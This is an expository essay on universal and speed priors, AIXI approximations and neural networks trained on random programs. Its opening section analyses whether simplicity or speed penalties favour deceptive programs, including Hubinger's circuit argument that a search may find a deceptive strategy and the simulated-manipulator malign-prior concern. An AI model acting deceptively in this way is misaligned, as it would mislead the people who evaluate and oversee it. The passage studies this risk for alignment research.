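*Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice* (Bricman, 2022) quotes a related example from a report by Christiano, Xu and Ajeya Cotra on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. A system could answer a question by looking up the answer in its own model of the world, or by simulating a human observer's reasoning to work out what the human would believe. The lookup seems faster, but it may take longer if the system's model is much larger than the human's. Bricman also notes that finding an answer people would superficially approve of may be quicker than finding one they would endorse after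 long reflection.

Even if deception always takes longer, a logarithmic penalty hardly discourages it. Suppose an honest program takes a million steps, and a deceptive one needs another million to decide whether anyone is checking. Under $S_{Kt}$, doubling the running time adds only one bit to the penalty. If the deceptive program is two bits shorter, it gets twice the honest program's weight.

The conjecture avoids this difficulty by considering only the fastest program, but then the definition of speed matters. If speed is measured by the running time on the slowest input, a program can use the spare time on easier inputs to plan its deception. Averaging the running time over inputs removes that opportunity. The fastest method can also depend on the machine. For example, a one-tape Turing machine needs about $n \log n$ steps to check that a string of $n$ symbols is a run of zeros followed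 by equally many ones, while a two-tape machine needs only about $n$.

Evan Hubinger sketched a more serious counterexample in 2019, using circuits, which are networks of logic gates. He argued that if some solution to a task in a given family can be deceptive, one can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive too. The problem comes from circuits that search for solutions. Suppose a system must solve 1,000 kinds of maze. Separate circuits with 100 gates each would need 100,000 gates, but one circuit that searches for a strategy might need only 20,000, so a penalty on size favors the search. If the search tries short strategies first and stops when one works, the short strategy it finds may be deceptive.

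The same thing can happen with running time. As Xu explains, the fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for a program and run whichever one the search finds. Requiring the search to find a fast program could make the whole process slower. A speed penalty on the outer program therefore doesn't ensure that the inner one avoids unnecessary work.

### Programs, circuits and neural networks

Programs and circuits lead to different priors, although people working in this area often treat them as interchangeable in their arguments. A program can repeat an instruction, so a few lines can specify a billion steps, whereas a circuit without loops uses each gate once per input and so needs about a billion gates for a billion operations.

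Under $S_{Kt}$, the program that simulates the manipulators' universe has a weight of about $2^{-657}$. As a circuit, the same computation would need about $10^{150}$ gates, so a prior that halves a circuit's weight for each gate would give it a weight of $2^{-10^{150}}$. Such a prior makes Christiano's simulated civilisation irrelevant, though a deceptive strategy might still fit into a small circuit.

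A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A lookup table for a million 20-bit inputs needs millions of gates, but its depth can be only about 25 because most of them work in parallel. Penalising depth can therefore favour memorising the answers over calculating them with a deeper circuit, while penalising size discourages the table.

Neither kind of prior describes an ordinary neural network well. A standard feedforward network performs the same number of operations on every input, whatever its weights. Training changes only the weights, so a penalty on running time can't separate honest weights from deceptive ones. For the penalty to do so, the designers have to let the amount of computation vary. Bricman's example is adaptive computation time, a method in which a network learns how many steps to take on each input and is penalized for taking more.

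Some researchers conclude that intuitions about short or fast programs are a poor guide to neural networks. They think a function's probability under the network's random starting weights matters more. A commenter on Bricman's post thinks that simplicity will still matter, because agents are much smaller than their environment and have to generalise. Christiano, according to Xu, expects roughly the same argument to apply to the prior implicit in neural networks. A network of realistic size cannot simulate a universe, so that part of the argument does not carry over. Kosoy's version might carry over, because it requires only the ability to reason about simulators, but we can't tell from bit counts for programs whether training would produce such reasoning.

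There appears to be no proof that $M$ is malign and no experiment that tests the conjecture about the fastest program. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of posts on the subject, was last edited in February 2026, and its newest entry is Wyeth's informal discussion from April 2025. Testing the conjecture directly would require finding the fastest program for a task and proving that no faster one exists. Exhaustive search can do this only for very small tasks, which leave a program little room to model its evaluators.

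## What can a tractable prior show about an intractable one?

Nobody can compute the universal prior $M$, so claims about it rest on proofs or on guesses about program lengths. We can also get evidence from a Bayesian mixture that runs on an ordinary computer, by feeding it data, reading off its predictions and changing one part at a time. Whether the results also hold for $M$ depends on what the two priors have in common.

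### What makes a good testbed?

A prior is a useful testbed if we can calculate its predictions, or at least compare an approximation with an exact answer. It must also share the feature under study with the intractable prior, and we need to know which results depend on what we removed to make it tractable.

The two-lever agent from the section on AIXI meets these conditions for one question, namely why a dogmatic belief survives. The agent has only two hypotheses, so its posterior can be computed in one line of arithmetic. The belief survives because pulling lever A never tests it. Adding infinitely many other environments does not change this, and Leike and Hutter's general proof uses the same fact.

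Context-tree weighting (CTW), which mixes over all Markov models up to a chosen depth, would be a poor testbed for studying how $M$ predicts after a run of ones. After $n$ ones in a row, $M$ gives a zero a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, which jumps up when $n$ is a round number. Under CTW, the probability falls smoothly, roughly as $1/(2n)$. No experiment with CTW would reveal the jumps, because a context tree cannot single out a particular value of $n$.

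### MC-AIXI-CTW

In the earliest test of this kind, *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) presented what they called the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. AIXI is an agent that plans by considering all possible futures and learns with a universal mixture, and they replaced both the planning method and the mixture.

Exact planning over $m$ steps requires evaluating every sequence of actions and percepts. With four actions and 16 possible percepts, there are $64^m$ sequences, or about $10^{18}$ for ten steps. MC-AIXI-CTW instead samples possible futures by drawing simulated percepts from its own mixture. It keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action and takes more samples from the promising branches.

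The agent learns with a version of CTW that takes actions into account. A mixture of environments is itself an environment, so the planner can sample from it directly. The planner also updates the mixture along each imagined future, as if the percepts had really arrived, so it can find that an action is worth taking for the information it provides. The agent would also share AIXI's weakness, since it too would avoid lever B if its mixture gave 90.9% to "lever B leads to hell".

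Veness and colleagues reported encouraging results on various random and partially observable tasks. The hardest was a modified Pac-Man game with about $10^{60}$ possible states. According to *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), the agent learned several key tactics and kept improving.

These results showed that AIXI's design could lead to a working program, but they are weaker evidence about AIXI itself. The agent may play badly because it used too few samples or because no context tree of that depth can express the pattern, and AIXI has neither limitation. CTW's probabilities also add up to one at every step, so studying the agent cannot help decide whether AIXI should treat missing probability as death or as ignorance.

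### Universal agents in a grid world

Until 2017, almost everything known about AIXI's variants came from theorems about their long-run behaviour. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared several of them in small simulated worlds. An agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid and can move in four directions or stay where it is. It sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. Walking over an empty tile gives a reward of −1 and bumping into a wall gives −10. A few tiles are dispensers, which look like empty tiles but give a reward of 100 with a fixed probability $\theta$. The best policy is to find the dispenser with the highest $\theta$ and stay there.

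With finitely many hypotheses, such an agent can update its beliefs exactly. Suppose exactly one of the grid's 100 tiles is a dispenser, which pays with probability $\theta = 0.75$ at each step the agent spends on it. If every tile is equally likely to be the dispenser, each starts with a probability of 1%. After the agent spends one step on a tile without being paid, the probability that this tile is the dispenser falls to about 0.25%.

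In the same set-up, agents that the long-run theorems do not distinguish can behave differently. The minimum description length agent, for example, acts on the hypothesis with the best balance of simplicity and fit. Suppose "the dispenser is here" is ten bits simpler than the truth, and the agent weighs simplicity and fit equally. Each step without a reward has probability 1/4 under this hypothesis and 1 under the truth, so it adds two bits of evidence against the hypothesis. After six such steps, the evidence outweighs the ten-bit advantage and the agent leaves. If the dispenser always gave a reward, one step without a reward would rule out the hypothesis.

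Other agents ignore reward and look for knowledge. The Kullback–Leibler version values a percept by how much it reduces the uncertainty in the agent's posterior. The Shannon version values percepts to which its mixture assigned low probability. In a deterministic world, both lead to exploration. If one tile displays a fresh coin toss at every step, the Shannon agent gains one bit per step by staring at it, even when it already knows the tosses are random. The Kullback–Leibler agent soon has nothing left to learn there and moves on.

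This difference does not depend on the size of the grid or the number of hypotheses. It would also appear under a universal prior, because a fair coin remains unpredictable to $M$. The agents' scores matter less, because Aslanides and colleagues describe their experiments as qualitative illustrations and the algorithms as models of rational behaviour, not as practical learning methods. By then, deep networks had reached superhuman scores on Atari games and at Go.

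### Teaching a network to predict like a mixture

A neural network can learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture without calculating a posterior. For example, we could use the flat prior from the first section to choose one of the three coins with equal probability, toss it many times, and train the network to predict each toss, then repeat this with a newly chosen coin each time. The average log loss is lowest when the network's predictions equal those of the mixture. After seven heads, an ideally trained network would therefore give another head a probability of 96.5%, as Bayes' rule did.

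In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues replaced the coins with random programs. Sampling from $M$ in principle needs only a universal machine and coin flips, but the programs and their output can be infinitely long, and the programs can run forever. The team therefore limited program length, the number of steps and output length. The resulting prior approaches $M$ from below as the three limits grow.

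Their reference machine is a variant of a minimal programming language with only seven instructions, modified so that every random string of instructions is a valid program. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and printed up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, from 898 parameters to 4.7 million. The five kinds included transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time. Each training run used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or about 16 billion symbols if every sequence had the full 256.

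For comparison, the team also trained networks on two other kinds of data.

| Data | Benchmark | Result on sequences of 256 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-order Markov sources | CTW, the exact optimum | The largest transformer and LSTM match it |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string | Correct answers | The largest transformer is clearly best |
| Random programs | A loose upper limit on the loss of the ideal predictor | All the networks beat it |

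The first row is the most informative because it is the only one for which the best possible predictions are known. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated the Markov data by drawing trees of depth up to 24 from the prior that CTW mixes over. CTW is therefore the Bayes-optimal predictor, and if a network predicts worse than CTW, the cause must be the network or its training. The LSTM that matched CTW had about 478,000 parameters, a tenth as many as the transformer.

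The task is easier than a depth of 24 suggests. Half of the trees have no split, so half of the sequences come from a simple biased coin, although the average tree has 13 leaves. The LSTMs still predicted well on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, but the transformers did not. CTW's formula applies at any length, so these transformers had learned the right answers for short sequences but not a rule that extends to longer ones.

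The last row is much weaker evidence about $M$. To obtain the upper limit, the team removed redundant instructions from the program that had generated each output and calculated the prior probability of what was left. The ideal predictor adds up the probabilities of all programs with that output, so its loss may be far lower. A network's loss can therefore be below the limit and still be well above the ideal predictor's.

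Some of what the networks learned from random programs transferred to the other data. The transformers became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and the LSTMs improved most on the Markov sources. The team takes this as a sign that random programs contain reusable patterns, but does not claim that the networks share the universality of $M$.

### How far can one change the prior?

Most random programs print nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that drawing programs in a different way raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. Changing how programs are drawn need not mean giving up a universal prior. Their paper contains a shorter proof of a result like Sterkenburg's, that programs drawn with a biased coin still give a universal prior for some reference machine.

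The proof requires the probabilities of the programs to form a proper measure. If a program of $\ell$ bits had weight $4^{-\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$, the total weight would halve with every additional bit. The team states that the prediction for the next toss of a fair coin would then fall below 1/3 infinitely often, although it should approach 1/2. Schmidhuber's speed prior $S_{\text{Fast}}$ penalises length in the same way, before it applies its penalty for time.

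Anyone designing a testbed needs to know which changes to the prior preserve the guarantee. Drawing the programs with a biased coin preserves it, but squaring the weights, which looks like a similar change, destroys it.

### From random programs to real data

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) later examined whether training on random computation helps with text, images and sound. He generated the data by feeding random characters through a small LSTM with random weights, feeding the output through another, and so on. He trained a transformer to predict the results.

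Repeating the process broadens the prior, because each round can produce patterns that the previous distribution could not. If a random computation copies its input unchanged with probability $p$, each round gives every output at least $p$ times its previous probability. A round therefore adds at most $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of regret relative to the previous distribution, or about ten bits when $p = 1/1000$. With suitable networks, enough rounds produce a distribution that dominates, up to a constant factor, that of a universal machine stopped after any chosen number of steps, but the factor shrinks exponentially with that number.

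After about 20 million training sequences, the transformers could predict Wikipedia text and program code without having been trained on either. They did substantially better than Markov models fitted to the same context on real data, but worse on most of the artificial data. They could not solve a task in which six random bits are followed by the same bits in reverse, even though a very short program can describe it. When Bloem trained the model further on real data, it converged about a million examples sooner than an untrained one. He admits that calling the method universal is a slight overstatement.

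*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to choose the programs. This generator earns a reward when a program's output would push the learner further in the direction it has recently been improving. Rewarding difficulty alone would not work, because the generator could produce random bytes. With more computation, the learner got steadily better at predicting text, images and music it had never trained on. However, the team used real text and DNA to choose the training settings, and all the models had fewer than 25 million parameters.

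The same learner improved much more slowly when trained on programs from a fixed prior that favours short ones, and it showed little ability to pick up a new task from examples. A search of 164 million programs drawn from that prior found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The generator had produced all of these by round 512. Hand-designed grammars still gave better results on text and code, where their structure fits the data.

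The poor result on such patterns comes from learning the prior by sampling, which $M$ does not have to do, so it does not show that a universal prior is a poor guide to them. Suppose that all programs for Fibonacci-like sequences have a total prior probability of $2^{-28}$, about one in 270 million, which would explain why none turned up. An exact mixture would incur at most 28 bits of extra loss in recognising the pattern, equivalent to a few symbols of data. A network that learns from samples would have to sample hundreds of millions of programs to see a single example.

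Training on random programs can also teach a network to execute programs it is given. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a small transformer to execute meaningless random programs step by step. It could then run human-written programs, including binary multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles. This is relevant to whether a network can represent arbitrary programs, as an approximation of $M$ would need to. It does not test induction, because the network is shown the program rather than having to infer it from the output.

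### Measuring the prior inside a neural network

An untrained neural network also has a prior of sorts over functions, because choosing its weights at random produces some functions more often than others. Chris Mingard and three colleagues measured these frequencies in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025).

They studied Boolean functions, which turn a row of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. These functions are suitable because a short table describes each one completely. For seven input bits, the table has 128 entries, so there are $2^{128}$ (about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$) functions. A uniform prior over them would make learning impossible, as it does for sequences.

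As Sterkenburg summarises the results, the distribution over functions produced by random networks is far from that uniform prior. The probability that a random network computes a function $f$ roughly follows $2^{-\tilde K(f)}$, where $\tilde K$ is a measure of complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by finding repeated blocks. The pattern hardly changes when the random weights come from a different distribution.

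The exponent matters because there are many more complex functions than simple ones. About $2^k$ functions have a complexity near $k$ bits. If each has weight $2^{-k}$, their total weight is about the same for every $k$, so simple functions get a substantial share of the prior. If each has weight $2^{-k/2}$ instead, functions of 100 bits have about $2^{40}$ times the total weight of functions of 20 bits. A network with that weaker bias toward simplicity would nearly always start from a function close to noise.

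Direct counting can confirm the relationship only for the simpler functions. In a billion random networks, a function with probability $2^{-30}$ turns up about once, and one with probability $2^{-128}$ practically never does.

Mingard and colleagues treat $\tilde K$ as a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity and see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction. But $\tilde K$ can differ greatly from Kolmogorov complexity. The binary digits of $\pi$ appear to contain no more repeated blocks than random digits do, so a compressor that looks for repeated blocks assigns them high complexity, even though a short program can print them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) concludes that such compressors are weak tests of Solomonoff-like induction. It favours systematically running many small machines and counting how often each output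 appears, which works only for short outputs.

The small tables cause a further difficulty because the complexities assigned by two reference machines can differ by the length of a translator, which may well exceed 128 bits. Complexities for functions of seven inputs span only 128 bits, so without a fixed reference machine, Kolmogorov complexity gives almost no information about which of these functions is simpler.

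The measurement is valuable even without the connection to $M$, because it identifies a bias towards functions with repetitive tables and lets researchers ask which real data have that property. Sterkenburg likewise considers the finding interesting but the appeal to Solomonoff's optimality close to meaningless.

### Does every predictor approximate $M$?

His reason is a general objection to approximating $M$. He argues that for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a set of limits under which that predictor counts as an approximation.

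Laplace's rule of succession is an example. Suppose a machine uses its input to generate data according to Laplace's rule if the first bit is 0. If the first bit is 1, it skips the next 1,000 bits and then behaves like an ordinary universal machine, which makes it universal too. An approximation that considers only instructions within the first 1,000 bits finds only Laplace's rule, so it makes the same predictions. Raising the limit brings in all the other programs, and the approximation converges to a universal prior. By this standard, Laplace's rule is an early stage of Solomonoff induction, even though it never learns the sequence 101010….

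The objection applies to *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), which builds a model's trained weights into the universal machine and then interprets training as a search for short programs that generate the data. One could build any other predictor into the machine in the same way, so the construction does not distinguish a language model from Laplace's rule.

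Sterkenburg also doubts that "approximate $M$" is useful advice. The advice doesn't determine which universal machine to aim for or which approximation works better in the short run, and any computable method loses the guarantee that made $M$ attractive. In his view, the advice then amounts to little more than a suggestion to include as many hypotheses as possible.

A defender of testbeds can accept all of this and reply that a testbed only has to preserve the mechanism behind a particular result, meaning the facts from which the result follows. It need not be close to $M$ in general. One can check whether the mechanism is preserved by looking at which assumptions the proof uses and whether $M$ satisfies them. The choice of machine cannot make a false assumption true, so the objection does not apply. On this view, however, a tractable prior's behaviour in an experiment is no evidence about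 $M$ if nobody can explain why it behaved that way.

### One result that carries over and one that does not

The error bound for a Bayesian mixture carries over. Veness and colleagues prove it for an agent in an environment $\mu$ that need not be in the agent's class. For any fixed sequence of actions, the mixture's total expected squared error over $n$ steps is at most

$$\min_{\rho}\,\big\{ -\ln w(\rho) + D_n(\mu \,\|\, \rho) \big\},$$

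where $\rho$ ranges over the environments in the class, $w(\rho)$ is the prior weight, and $D_n(\mu \,\|\, \rho)$ is the expected extra log loss, in natural units, of a predictor that uses $\rho$ instead of the truth. The proof needs only dominance and the fact that squared error is never greater than expected extra log loss.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and the closest hypothesis in the class gives heads a probability of 0.88 and has a prior weight of 1/1000. The weight contributes 6.9 to the bound, however many tosses there are. The mismatch between the probabilities contributes about 0.002 per toss, so its total is smaller than the weight's contribution after a thousand tosses, at 2, but much larger after a million, at 2,000.

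The same formula holds for AIXI. A computable environment is in AIXI's class, so the mismatch is zero and the bound becomes $K(\mu)\ln 2$. An experiment that measures how a CTW agent's errors depend on the weight of the true model therefore illustrates a relationship that also holds for AIXI. For both agents, the bound covers only the percepts that follow the actions they take.

Every tractable prior fails permanently on some computable sequence, but $M$ has no such sequence, because the failure follows from computability and $M$ is not computable. CTW of any fixed depth fails in this way, and a deeper tree or a richer class only changes which sequence it fails on. Tests on tractable priors alone could therefore wrongly suggest that every prior has such a sequence.

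### Can a prior be universal and tractable?

A prior that was both universal and tractable would remove the need for a testbed, and Vanessa Kosoy has looked for one. "Universal" would have to mean something weaker than learning every sequence that a polynomial-time program can print, because of the limits on efficient predictors described in the section on speed priors.

A prior of the kind Kosoy wants would have to favour short rules, such as "copy the symbol twenty places back", and still allow an efficient algorithm to find them in the data. The priors in this section each achieve part of this. Bloem points out that one can sample from a mixture that dominates a very broad class, such as all polynomial-time machines. Sampling from it is much easier than predicting with it, so he trains a network to predict. CTW predicts exactly and quickly, but it has no short description for a rule like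 the copying one.
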